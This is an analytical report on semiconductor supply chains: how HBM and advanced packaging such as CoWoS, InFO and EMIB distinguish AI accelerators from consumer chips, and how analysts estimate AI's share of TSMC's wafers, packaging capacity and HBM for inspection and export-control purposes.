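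This check would miss several AI chips. NVIDIA sells the Groq 3 LPX for use alongside Rubin. According to Wu and colleagues, a system of these processors has 128 GB of memory on the dies and no DRAM in their packages. On-chip memory is very fast, and reading from it takes roughly a hundredth of the energy of reading from DRAM, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. But it takes up a lot of silicon. The whole LPX system could not hold the 200 GB model from the earlier example, while a single Rubin could. Cerebras also relies on memory built into its wafer-sized processors, which Amazon uses together with Trainium. Ma and Patterson note that Groq and Cerebras later had to add external DRAM because language models had become too large for their on-chip memory.

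Other AI chips use the same memory as consumer products. Qualcomm's Dragonfly AI200 uses LPDDR, and the RTX PRO 6000 uses GDDR7. TrendForce says that AI chips are now the main source of growing demand for GDDR7, so GDDR7 is no longer a sign of a gaming card. Designers also have a strong financial reason to look for alternatives to HBM, which made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025. One candidate is high-bandwidth flash, which stacks the kind of memory used for storage. Ma and Patterson estimate that one stack could hold 512 GB, though flash wears out with repeated writing and the chip would still need some DRAM.

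HBM could also spread to products other than AI accelerators. AMD put it in some gaming cards between 2015 and 2019, and Intel sold a laptop processor with HBM in 2018. JEDEC lists high-end graphics cards and servers among the uses of HBM4. Cost makes a wider return to consumer products unlikely for now. Ma and Patterson report that HBM's price per gigabyte rose 35 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while the price of DDR4, an older type of ordinary memory, almost halved between 2022 and 2025. A new JEDEC standard, SPHBM4, could lower the cost of using HBM by putting the same DRAM dies on a different base die that works with ordinary package materials. If it brings HBM into more kinds of product, an inspector will also have to check the number of stacks and the processor beside them.

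## Checking the package: how dies and memory are joined

An accelerator's processor dies and HBM first come together at the packaging plant, where an inspector can count both and see how the plant joins them. TSMC, ASE and Amkor package both AI accelerators and consumer chips, but most accelerators go through CoWoS lines that phone and PC chips hardly use.

### How CoWoS works

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of assembly. TSMC attaches chips to a wafer of interposers, cuts up the wafer and mounts each piece on a substrate, a small circuit board that forms the base of the package. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes the steps for the original version, CoWoS-S.

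To make the interposer, TSMC starts with a blank silicon wafer. It etches deep, narrow holes, lines them with insulation and fills them with copper. The filled holes are through-silicon vias like the ones in HBM, except that at this point they stop partway through the wafer. TSMC then builds several layers of copper wiring on top and adds tiny copper pillars tipped with solder. The interposer has wiring but no transistors, so a factory doesn't need N3 or N5 equipment to make it.

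Next, a machine takes processor dies and HBM stacks that have already passed their own tests and places them on the pillars. An oven melts the solder to fix them in place. Resin then fills the narrow gap under the dies to protect the joints, and more resin covers the dies. After polishing the surface flat, TSMC turns the wafer over and grinds the interposer down to about 0.1 mm, which exposes the other ends of the vias.

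TSMC adds larger solder bumps to the exposed side, cuts the wafer into pieces and solders each piece to its substrate. Final testing follows, and it takes longer with each generation. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* says that NVIDIA's Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, Hopper, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

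This work is necessary because an HBM3E stack must fit its 1,024 data connections into a width of 11 mm. TSMC's *Integrated Fan-Out (InFO) Wafer Level Packaging* lists phone packages with wires and gaps each a little under 10 micrometres wide. At 10 micrometres, 1,024 wires side by side would take up about 20 mm, nearly twice the width of the stack. With wires and gaps of 2 micrometres, which TSMC can make on one of its CoWoS interposers, they would take up about 4 mm.

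### The S, R and L variants

In CoWoS-S, the interposer is a single piece of silicon. It can exceed the reticle limit because TSMC prints several neighbouring fields and joins their patterns. According to WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)*, interposers grew from about 1,070 mm² in 2012 to 2,500 mm² in 2022. But *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) points out that a sheet of silicon 0.1 mm thick can crack or peel during assembly, and that the risk rises with its size. TSMC's *CoWoS* gives a maximum of 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 mm², for CoWoS-S.

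CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper, which bend more easily and cost less but have coarser wiring. CoWoS-L uses a moulded interposer with small silicon bridges embedded where two dies meet. The bridges carry the dense wiring between dies, while coarser wiring elsewhere carries power and other signals. CoWoS-L can be larger because no piece of silicon has to span the whole package. TSMC has made it in volume since 2024, at first at 3.5 reticles. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* reports that TSMC has begun mass production at 5.5 reticles and claims a yield of over 98 per cent.

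NVIDIA's H100 uses CoWoS-S. Its package has an 814 mm² processor die surrounded by six blocks that look like HBM, but in the common 80 GB version one block is blank silicon that only supports the structure. An inspector who counted the blocks would therefore overestimate the memory. Blackwell uses CoWoS-L. Early yields were poor, according to Epoch AI, until a mask change solved the problem in late 2024.

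### Packages for phones and PCs

TSMC makes InFO, its package for phone processors, by setting tested dies in moulding resin and then building the wiring directly across the dies and the resin around them. The wiring fans out beyond the edges of the die, hence the name "integrated fan-out". Copper columns run up through the resin beside the die and connect to a standard DRAM package on top. The finished stack is less than 1 mm thick because it has neither an interposer nor a substrate. TSMC has shipped InFO packages in high volume since 2016.

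Dillinger (2020), in *Highlights of the TSMC Technology Symposium*, calls InFO "die-first" and CoWoS "die-last". A wiring fault in an InFO package ruins a good processor die because the die is already in place, whereas with CoWoS TSMC can check the interposer's wiring before it adds any dies or HBM. Phone companies can accept InFO's risk because their dies are cheap. At the $31 per die estimated earlier, a 5 per cent loss adds less than $2 in wasted silicon to each working chip.

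Many PC processors and gaming cards use an ordinary flip-chip package. The packaging firm turns the die face down so that its solder bumps meet pads on the substrate, heats it to melt the solder, cleans it and fills the gap between die and substrate with resin. SemiAnalysis notes that foundries, chipmakers with their own factories, and outsourced assembly and test firms (OSATs) all offer flip-chip packaging.

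| | CoWoS | InFO with memory on top | Ordinary flip chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical product | AI accelerator | Phone processor | PC processor or gaming card |
| Position of the memory | Beside the processor, in the same package | On top of the processor | On the circuit board |
| What connects the die to the outside | Interposer and substrate | Wiring built onto the die | Substrate |

According to the Czech news site Centrum.cz, neither NVIDIA nor AMD uses CoWoS packaging for its consumer graphics processors. The package is therefore a good way to distinguish gaming cards from accelerators, which are hard to tell apart by die size.

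### What a wafer holds and what a failure costs

Epoch AI estimates the size of an interposer by laying out the processor dies and HBM stacks that it has to carry, with 11 by 11 mm for each stack. NVIDIA's B200, the first version of Blackwell, has two processor dies of about 800 mm² and eight stacks:

2 × 800 + 8 × 121 = 2,568 mm².

Suppose that each die measures 32 by 25 mm. Two dies laid flat with their long edges together form a block of 32 by 50 mm, with room for four memory stacks along each 50 mm side. With small gaps between the pieces, the interposer measures about 55 by 52 mm, or 2,860 mm². That is slightly too large for CoWoS-S, which is consistent with NVIDIA's choice of CoWoS-L.

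A 300 mm wafer with an unusable rim of 3 mm holds 16 of these rectangular interposers, in three rows of four and two rows of two. (The earlier approximation for dies gives only 11 or 12, because it is inaccurate for pieces this large.) The 16 interposers cover about two-thirds of the wafer, and the rest, around the curved edge, is wasted.

The next table uses Epoch AI's central estimates for the B200's dies and memory, and its figure of $17,000 for the price of a CoWoS-L wafer. The count of 62 dies per processor wafer comes from the earlier calculation.

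| Part of the package | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two processor dies | 2 × $17,000 ÷ (62 × 60% yield) | $914 |
| HBM | 192 GB × $15 | $2,880 |
| CoWoS-L packaging | $17,000 ÷ 16 | $1,062 |
| Total | | $4,856 |

If 5 per cent of packages fail and nothing in them can be saved, the working ones have to cover the cost of the failures:

$4,856 ÷ 0.95 ≈ $5,112.

Packaging failures add $256 to the cost of each working B200. About $152 of that is wasted HBM, $48 is wasted processor dies and $56 is wasted packaging work. To get 100,000 working B200s, the plant has to start about 105,300 and scrap about 5,300, which contain 10,500 good dies and 42,000 HBM stacks. The scrap costs about $26 million, but when HBM is scarce, losing the stacks may matter more than losing the money.

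The cost of packaging failures depends heavily on the yield. Epoch AI's cost estimate for the B200 allows for packaging yields from 65 to 95 per cent. At 65 per cent, failures would add about $2,600 to the cost of each working chip, compared with about $100 at the 98 per cent that TSMC claims for its largest current packages.

High yields are harder to maintain in larger packages. The cost formula in *Cost-Aware Exploration for Chiplet-Based Architecture with Advanced Packaging Technologies* (2022) multiplies the success rates of the bonds, then divides the cost of everything in the package by the result. If each of the B200's ten pieces bonds successfully 99.5 per cent of the time, about 95 per cent of packages work. TSMC plans a package for 2028 with 20 stacked computing chips and 20 HBM stacks. At the same success rate per piece, about 82 per cent of these 40-piece packages would work.

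To produce 100,000 working B200s, the packaging plant would take in about 210,500 processor dies and 842,000 HBM stacks. An inspector could compare the plant's intake records with the records of the foundry and the memory makers. US export rules already rely on packaging firms in a similar way, by keeping a list of approved firms.

### Shared companies, mostly separate lines

Epoch AI estimates that four US designers of AI chips used nearly 90% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025. Patel and colleagues wrote in July 2023 that AI already accounted for the vast majority of CoWoS demand.

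Events that year are good evidence that the CoWoS lines were largely separate from consumer production. Sales of phones and PCs were weak, so TSMC was using less than 70 per cent of its N5 capacity and NVIDIA had no trouble getting extra wafers for the H100. But the slump freed hardly any CoWoS capacity, because consumer chips had not been using it. NVIDIA ordered the wafers anyway, and TSMC stored them almost finished until it had room to package the dies. An inspector who only counted wafers would have overestimated how fast NVIDIA was making accelerators.

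The separation is weaker for equipment. Patel and colleagues say that TSMC can use some of its fan-out equipment, which mainly served phone processors, for CoWoS steps such as plating, grinding, moulding and placing dies. TSMC's packaging plant in Zhunan, which opened in 2023, has space for both CoWoS and InFO. If a phone package measures 200 mm², about 290 fit on a wafer, compared with 16 B200 interposers. Moving equipment from InFO to CoWoS would therefore displace many phone packages for each accelerator gained, although some CoWoS steps need equipment that an InFO line doesn't have.

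TechInsights' *Mobile Packaging* (2026), which draws on teardowns of Apple, Samsung and Huawei phone processors, says that phone packaging is changing as AI chips get priority for advanced wafers and memory. The main pressure on phones comes from competition for those wafers and memory, not from a shortage of CoWoS packaging.

A price rise would also affect AI accelerators and consumer chips differently. TSMC is reportedly considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20 per cent, which would add about $210 to a B200 in the example above. Asianet Newsable, an Indian news site, suggests the increase could also make iPhones and MacBooks more expensive. That seems unlikely, since iPhone processors have long used InFO rather than CoWoS. Centrum.cz expects little or no effect on PCs, because Intel packages its own Core processors and most of AMD's Ryzen processors use ordinary packages.

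*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who say that NVIDIA and Apple dominate TSMC's advanced production and packaging. This is consistent with the evidence for separate lines, because "advanced packaging" includes both InFO and CoWoS.

### Server and consumer chips that use advanced packaging

CoWoS has always been used for more than AI. One of its first customers, in 2012, was Xilinx, which makes chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. Some network switches and supercomputer processors also use it. Demand for server CPUs is now growing, and Tom's Hardware reports that they are competing with GPUs and custom AI chips for advanced packaging.

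Some of that work goes to other companies. UDN's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* reports that ASE packages NVIDIA's Vera CPU, AMD's Venice server CPU and some Broadcom switch chips. ASE has its own fan-out process, FoCoS, and analysts expect its capacity to reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, 50% more than they had previously forecast. None of these chips is an accelerator, so the volume of advanced packaging overstates the number of accelerators.

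Consumer chips are also starting to use several dies in one package. Apple said in 2022 that a silicon interposer with more than 10,000 connections joins the two dies of its M1 Ultra desktop processor. AMD has sold gaming processors with an extra memory die stacked directly on the processor. These processors use a TSMC process called SoIC, and TSMC says stacks made this way can go into ordinary, CoWoS or InFO packages, for products from phones to AI chips. UDN's *AI 加速器需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預期* reports that TSMC is expanding SoIC capacity for customers such as Broadcom and Google, so makers of gaming processors and AI chips could compete for it.

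AMD's next PC processors, the Zen 6 generation, may make multi-die packaging more common. Centrum.cz reports that they will use a form of InFO, and that Amkor can also offer the process under licence. This comes from a single news site, and only a teardown or AMD's own documents could confirm it. Finding InFO in a package also doesn't show that the chip is a consumer product, because one version joins the parts of large networking chips, according to TSMC's *HPC Wafer Level System Integration*.

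An inspector therefore can't identify an accelerator just by finding several dies or an interposer in a package. The M1 Ultra has both, but no HBM. The combination of large processor dies, an interposer and HBM is very rare among current consumer chips. AMD's 2015 gaming cards did have it, and Amkor packaged them in much the same way as TSMC packages accelerators.

### How much CoWoS capacity exists

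TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so all the figures below are analysts' estimates or supply-chain reports. Epoch AI collected the figures up to the end of 2025 and gives one range for 2026. The two UDN articles relay an investment adviser's forecasts. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, repeats reports from the Taiwanese press, and Tom's Hardware cites TrendForce. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports market talk.

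| Date | Wafers per month | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 at year-end | Epoch AI |
| | Over 106,000 | Tom's Hardware |
| | 130,000 at year-end | TecnoAndroid |
| | 140,000 at year-end | UDN |
| 2027 | 180,000 at year-end | UDN |
| | At least 200,000 | Chen |
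| | 227,000 (target) | Tom's Hardware |
| End of 2028 | 220,000 | UDN |
| | 260,000 | TecnoAndroid |

The estimates agree that capacity grew nearly fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, but they differ by more than half for 2026. Part of the gap may arise because some figures are averages for the year and others are for December. Some analysts may also count wafers that TSMC's partners process. Forecasts for 2027 have mostly risen. The adviser cited by UDN expected 170,000 in February and 180,000 in June, and the higher figures in the table date from July and October.

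Wafers are also a poor measure of how many accelerators TSMC can package, because interposers keep getting larger. A wafer holds 16 interposers of the B200's size, but only 9 square ones of 5.5 reticles or 5 of 9.5 reticles, which is the size planned for 2027. With 70,000 wafers a month and 16 interposers per wafer, TSMC could start 1.1 million packages a month. With 227,000 wafers and 9 interposers per wafer, it could start 2 million. Wafer capacity would more than triple while the number of packages rose by about 80 per cent, though each package would contain more silicon.

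Analysts have also disagreed about how short CoWoS is. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues described it as tight but easing, because the shortage of N3 wafers had become the bigger problem. They argued that TSMC had no reason to build packaging lines for dies it couldn't make. But by July TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, was calling CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), and in September Chen found it was still in short supply. Wafers and packaging can be short at the same time, and which one limits production may change within a few months.

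### Where the lines are

TSMC's CoWoS lines are in Taiwan. Besides Zhunan, the company is expanding in Chiayi and Tainan, and UDN reports that it is also converting older factories that used smaller wafers. According to TecnoAndroid, TSMC's Arizona factory can make advanced dies but has no packaging lines yet, so TSMC flies the wafers to Taiwan for packaging.

TSMC reportedly plans to add CoWoS capacity in Arizona, and other firms are developing parts of the process in the United States. GlobalFoundries, a US-based foundry, has agreed to make silicon interposers there for TSMC under a five-year, $2 billion contract. Tom's Hardware reports that production will increase in the first half of 2028. The dies and HBM would still have to be attached to the interposers. Amkor and ASE's subsidiary SPIL, which NVIDIA names as its US packaging partners, could do that work.

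For now, the packaging lines are easy to find because most are in Taiwan, but this also exposes most accelerator production to an earthquake, a blockade or a war there. It gives Taiwan's government more direct access to this stage than any other government has.

### Other ways to package an accelerator

A customer who can't get enough CoWoS capacity can go to an outside packager. Chiam and colleagues report that NVIDIA used Amkor to package H200 accelerators for China. But ASE and Amkor don't make silicon interposers or bridges and have to buy them from a foundry such as UMC in Taiwan. Those purchases would give an inspector another record to check, and the foundry could notice large orders from an unknown packager.

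Intel's EMIB process uses small silicon bridges set into the substrate instead of an interposer. The dies sit on top, and each bridge connects the edges of two neighbouring dies. The original bridges have no vertical connections (vias), so power takes a longer route around them. The new version, EMIB-T, adds vias that carry power straight up through the bridges to the dies. Intel claims this reduces voltage loss by 68 to 80 per cent, according to *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026).

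Ahmad and colleagues consider EMIB-T the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large accelerators and expect Google to use it for its ninth-generation TPU. They think it trails CoWoS in some respects, such as the components that keep the power supply steady. Intel has shown a test package measuring 240 by 240 mm, about the area of 67 reticles, but it was badly warped.

TecnoAndroid reports Taiwanese estimates that EMIB-T capacity will be equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. The 2028 figure is roughly a sixth to a fifth of forecast CoWoS capacity. An inspector who counted only interposer wafers would miss the large number of accelerators that this capacity could package. EMIB isn't a reliable sign of an accelerator either, because Intel also uses it in server CPUs and used it in the 2018 laptop processor with HBM.

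TSMC is developing another process, CoPoS ("chip on panel on substrate"), which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. A square panel as wide as a wafer would hold 25 interposers of the B200's size instead of 16. Panels help more with larger packages, since only two or three of the 14-reticle interposers planned for 2028 would fit on a wafer.

Zafar reports in *NVIDIA's Feynman AI Chip Poised to Break the CoWoS Size Barrier* that analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects mass production of CoPoS to start in 2028. The adviser cited by UDN thought in June that it was too early to tell whether production would start in 2028 or 2029, and estimated an initial capacity equivalent to 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month. Once TSMC starts using panels, counting CoWoS wafers will no longer cover all of its own accelerator packaging, and inspectors will need to count the packages themselves.

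## Measuring how much shared capacity goes to AI

Published estimates of AI's share of advanced chip production range from about a tenth to more than half, mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI estimates that four US companies used about nine-tenths of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and of the world's HBM in 2025, but only a tenth of the wafers made on 3- to 5-nanometre processes. Chiam and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis expect AI to take nearly 60 per cent of TSMC's N3 wafers in 2026.

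### From sales to chips

Epoch AI's estimate covers NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon for each quarter of 2024 and 2025. These companies don't publish how many accelerators they make, so Epoch AI first estimates the number of chips of each type by dividing revenue from AI chips by estimated prices.

AI chips use factory capacity weeks before they are sold. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a chip's wafer about 10 weeks before the sale, and that the chip enters CoWoS packaging and receives its HBM about 8 weeks before. A quarter has 13 weeks, so 10/13 (77 per cent) of the wafers used for one quarter's sales count towards the previous quarter.

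Sales figures also leave out chips that a company has made but not sold. NVIDIA's accounts for January 2026 show inventory of $21.4 billion, valued at production cost. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 per cent of this to data-centre GPUs and converts that share into a number of chips using the estimated cost of their parts. Chips still in production made up $8.8 billion of the inventory. Epoch AI assumes that about 70 per cent of them had reached packaging, because a chip spends longer in packaging than in wafer testing and cutting.

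Some chips never reached a customer. NVIDIA wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s, slower accelerators for the Chinese market, after the US restricted their export in April 2025. Dividing that by Epoch AI's estimated cost per chip gives 600,000 to 700,000 H20s. Independent reports gave the same range, which is good evidence for the cost estimate, at least for this chip.

The figures for Google and Amazon are less reliable because their manufacturing partners hold the unsold chips, so Epoch AI extends the recent trend. For example, Amazon's Trainium2 volume rose from 210,000 chips in the first quarter of 2025 to 335,000 in the fourth, and Epoch AI assumes 390,000 for the first quarter of 2026. Many of those 390,000 chips would have used capacity in late 2025.

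### One million B200s

Three formulas convert chips into wafers, packages and memory. For one million of NVIDIA's B200s, we can use the earlier figures of 62 dies per processor wafer and 16 packages per CoWoS wafer, along with a 95 per cent packaging yield. Epoch AI's central estimates for the B200 are a die yield of 60 per cent and a memory price of $15 per gigabyte. Each chip has two dies, so a wafer holds enough for 31 chips:

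processor wafers = 1,000,000 ÷ (31 × 0.60 × 0.95) ≈ 56,600

CoWoS wafers = 1,000,000 ÷ (16 × 0.95) ≈ 65,800

HBM = 1,000,000 × 192 GB × $15 ÷ 0.95 ≈ $3.03 billion.

The last step is to divide these amounts by total supply, which Epoch AI estimates differently for each input. For processor wafers, it divides TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer. TSMC's 3-nanometre revenue was $8.01 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, which at $20,000 per wafer means about 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI then divides by 0.9 to estimate the world total, because TSMC has roughly 90 per cent of the world's capacity at these nodes. For CoWoS, it assumes steady growth between analysts' year-end estimates of capacity. It measures HBM in dollars to match published estimates of the market's yearly size, and works out the quarterly totals from the memory makers' revenue and market shares.

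| Input | One million B200s | Supply in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 nm wafers | 56,600 | 3.83 million | 1.5% |
| CoWoS wafers | 65,800 | About 645,000 | 10% |
| HBM | $3.03 billion | About $35 billion | 9% |

The B200 needs nearly as many processor wafers as CoWoS wafers. Its share of processor wafers is much smaller only because the world makes about six times as many processor wafers, mostly for other products.

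The price per wafer is the weakest input to the wafer count. If the true average price were 10 per cent higher than assumed, there would be about 9 per cent fewer wafers and AI's share would be larger. Epoch AI's estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometre shipments in 2025 are 4 to 13 per cent higher than SemiAnalysis's, depending on the quarter. An error of that size would not change the overall conclusion.

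### Results for 2025

The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates. Amazon's share of CoWoS is what remains after subtracting the other three companies from the total.

| Designer | CoWoS | HBM by value | 3–5 nm wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 59% | 69% | 7.4% |
| Google | 13% | 8% | Under 3% for these three together |
| AMD | 9% | 7% | |
| Amazon | About 7% | 6% | |
| All four | About 87% | About 90% | About 10% |

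Other estimates mostly agree. TrendForce puts NVIDIA's share of HBM at 68 per cent by value. Global Semi Research puts Google's CoWoS use at 80,000 wafers, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 81,000. JP Morgan's estimate is 96,000, but it covers all of Broadcom's chips, which may include some for companies other than Google.

A separate data insight by Epoch AI gives higher shares for the same year: over 90 per cent of both CoWoS and HBM, and about 12 per cent of advanced wafers. The changelog in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components Documentation* lists only the initial release, so it doesn't explain the difference.

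Most of the gap comes from the supply totals. In the data insight, Epoch AI assumed that wafers came 16 weeks before the sale instead of 10, so it compared the year's chips with supply from an earlier period. Production was growing fast, so supply was lower then, at about 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers instead of 3.83 million. Ten per cent of 3.83 million is 383,000 wafers, which is 11 to 12 per cent of the smaller total. The same adjustment raises the CoWoS share from 87 per cent to between 90 and 97 per cent.

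For HBM, the correction is too large. Ninety per cent of $35 billion is $31.5 billion, almost exactly the total supply of $31.6 billion given in the data insight, so the four companies' share would be nearly 100 per cent. The chip counts must therefore differ too. One known difference is that Epoch AI assumed in the data insight that only half of the unfinished chips had reached packaging.

The methodology's figures are more useful because they cover each quarter separately and include the chips that export rules stranded. But they differ from those in Epoch AI's May 2026 announcement of the data, which puts AI's share of wafers at about 11 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. In the methodology, the share rises from 7.1 per cent to about 10 per cent.

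All these figures understate AI's use of advanced wafers because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* leaves out accelerators from Meta, Microsoft, Huawei and several other companies, as well as the CPUs and networking chips in AI data centres. The supply that Epoch AI cannot assign to the four designers includes these omitted chips, phone and PC processors, unused capacity and errors in the estimates.

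### The shortage moves from packaging to memory

The quarterly figures show which input came closest to running out.

| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS | Four designers' share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

CoWoS supply eased because TSMC raised its capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to 66,000 during 2025. HBM supply tightened, partly because each chip used more of it. The B300, or Blackwell Ultra, has 288 GB of HBM. In the example above, replacing the B200s with B300s would raise the memory cost from $3.03 billion to $4.55 billion, or from 9 to 13 per cent of supply, while the packaging would stay about the same.

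Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before US export controls took effect. This helps explain why the four US designers had only 64 per cent of HBM that quarter, even though supply was already limited. After the controls began, more of the supply went to US companies.

Estimates for single quarters are less reliable than those for whole years. Epoch AI calls its CoWoS estimate for early 2025 fragile, because estimated demand is so close to supply that small errors can push the estimate above 100 per cent. Its HBM estimate for late 2025 depends on how much of NVIDIA's inventory it assigns to that quarter. Component spending shows the same trend, though. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of component spending on AI chips between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19 to 15 per cent.

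These estimates are already useful for export policy. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components*, recent US policy on selling NVIDIA's H200 to China requires evidence that the exports won't reduce the chip capacity available to US customers. NVIDIA reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Selling those would use no new capacity, but making another 700,000 would take about 99 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for 340,000 B300s. An estimate based only on processor wafers would miss most of this reduction in supply to US customers.

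### AI's share of N3

Chiam and colleagues modelled only TSMC's N3 family. In March 2026 they estimated AI's share of that year's output at just under 60 per cent and forecast 86 per cent for 2027. Unlike Epoch AI, they include the CPUs that control accelerators and the networking chips that connect them.

Epoch AI's total also includes the N5 family, which accounted for 63 per cent of 3–5 nm wafers in 2025. Most accelerators still used N5 that year, and Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers than its four AI designers combined. As accelerators move to N3, AI's share of N3 wafers is rising much faster than its share of all advanced wafers.

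A rough calculation puts the two estimates on a similar basis. TrendForce reports that TSMC started about 150,000 N3 wafers a month in the first half of 2026 and was expected to reach 180,000 a month early in the fourth quarter. That suggests about 1.9 million N3 wafers for the year, of which AI would take about 1.1 million. The calculation also assumes that TSMC makes as many N5-family wafers as in 2025, about 2.2 million, and that AI chips use 383,000 of them, the number the four designers used across both nodes that year. AI would then take about 1.5 million of 4.1 million wafers, or a little over a third. Some of the increase from a tenth comes from counting CPUs and networking chips, but most of it is probably real growth.

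The 60 per cent figure could be too high. Chiam and colleagues leave only about 40 per cent of N3 for all phone chips and non-AI CPUs, including those of Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel. But Bajarin (2026), in *The Reordering To AI/HPC*, estimated in January that Apple alone would take 37 per cent that year. If that estimate is right and the other companies together take 10 per cent, AI's share would be closer to half.

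The 2027 forecast is even less certain. Kundojjala and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, predicted in January that NVIDIA would use more N3 wafers than Apple by the fourth quarter of 2027. But if AI takes 86 per cent of N3 over the whole year, Apple can have at most 14 per cent, and NVIDIA should overtake Apple much sooner. SemiAnalysis seems to have raised its estimate of AI demand considerably between January and March.

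Later reports also suggest that AI's share of N3 is growing, but they don't give a new figure for it. N3 rose from 25 to 30 per cent of TSMC's sales between the first and second quarters of 2026. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) put second-quarter capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month, which is somewhat above the figure used here but still short of demand. Liu (2026), in *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs*, reports that phone-chip companies are moving their best chips to 2 nanometres mainly to avoid the crowded 3-nanometre process. That would leave a larger share of N3 for AI.

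### What phone wafers could produce

As mentioned earlier, Chiam and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for phones in 2026 could make about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs. They put the phone total at 437,000 wafers, which gives

700,000 ÷ (0.25 × 437,000) ≈ 6.4 GPUs per wafer.

This is far fewer than the size of the dies suggests. SemiAnalysis describes Rubin as having two reticle-sized computing dies and two smaller input/output dies. If we ignore the smaller dies and apply the yields used for the B200, a wafer would supply about 18 GPUs. Even at a die yield of 40 per cent, it would supply about 12.

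The most likely explanation is that the estimate covers the other N3 chips in a Rubin system, which Chiam and colleagues say include the Vera CPU, the switches that connect the GPUs and the signal processors in the optical cables. To bring the total down to 6.4, the extra chips for each GPU would have to use as much wafer capacity as 1.7 large dies at the lower yield, or 3.5 at the higher one. Half a CPU and a share of the switches and other chips could plausibly use as much as 1.7 dies, but 3.5 seems too much, so Chiam and colleagues may also be assuming poor yields.

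Another figure supports this reading. Kandek's (2026) notes on an interview with Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, give about 55,000 N3 wafers for one gigawatt of Rubin-class GPUs. At 6.4 GPUs per wafer, those wafers would yield about 350,000 GPUs, with about 2.8 kilowatts available for each. At 18 per wafer, they would yield nearly a million, with about 1 kilowatt for each. The older B200 draws that much before counting any CPUs, switches or cooling. However, both wafer figures come from SemiAnalysis, so they aren't independent.

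The estimate for Google's Ironwood, about 14 TPUs per wafer, also fits, because Ironwood systems need fewer CPUs and switches for each accelerator.

At about 580 good phone dies per wafer, the switch would mean some 63 million fewer phone processors, or 90 fewer for each Rubin. Weak phone sales might free some of the wafers anyway, but probably not a quarter, because sales have fallen mostly among makers of cheaper phones, which often use chips made on older processes.

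The extra 0.7 million Rubin GPUs, at 288 GB each, would also need about 200 million gigabytes of HBM, in 5.6 million stacks. That is about 5 per cent of the HBM demand that Chiam and colleagues expected for 2026, and it would be hard to obtain because the three main suppliers are effectively sold out. Kandek's figures suggest that the whole systems would need about 340,000 DRAM wafers, three times the number of N3 wafers that the phone companies gave up.

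Making fewer phones would free some ordinary DRAM, but memory makers have little reason to switch those wafers to HBM while ordinary memory is at least as profitable. Customers would probably have to offer more for HBM when negotiating 2027 prices.

Packaging is a smaller obstacle in terms of volume, but there is little spare capacity. If a CoWoS wafer holds between 9 and 16 Rubins, the extra GPUs would need roughly 46,000 to 82,000 wafers, less than one month of TSMC's estimated 2026 capacity. However, Bajarin estimated that demand for CoWoS exceeded supply by 15 to 20 per cent, and TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reported that the shortage had spread to packaging equipment, substrates and materials. Without memory and packaging, TSMC could only store the extra GPU wafers, as it did with NVIDIA's in 2023.

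### How TSMC divides scarce wafers

TSMC has to choose between customers because it can't expand quickly. Bajarin estimated in January that TSMC could supply 20 to 25 per cent fewer wafers than customers would buy if capacity were unlimited. Another N3 factory in Tainan should start mass production in the first half of 2027, followed by one in Arizona later that year, according to TrendForce.

Foundries can ration wafers by charging more. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that TSMC would raise N3 prices by up to 15 per cent in the second half of 2026 and by another 5 to 10 per cent in 2027.

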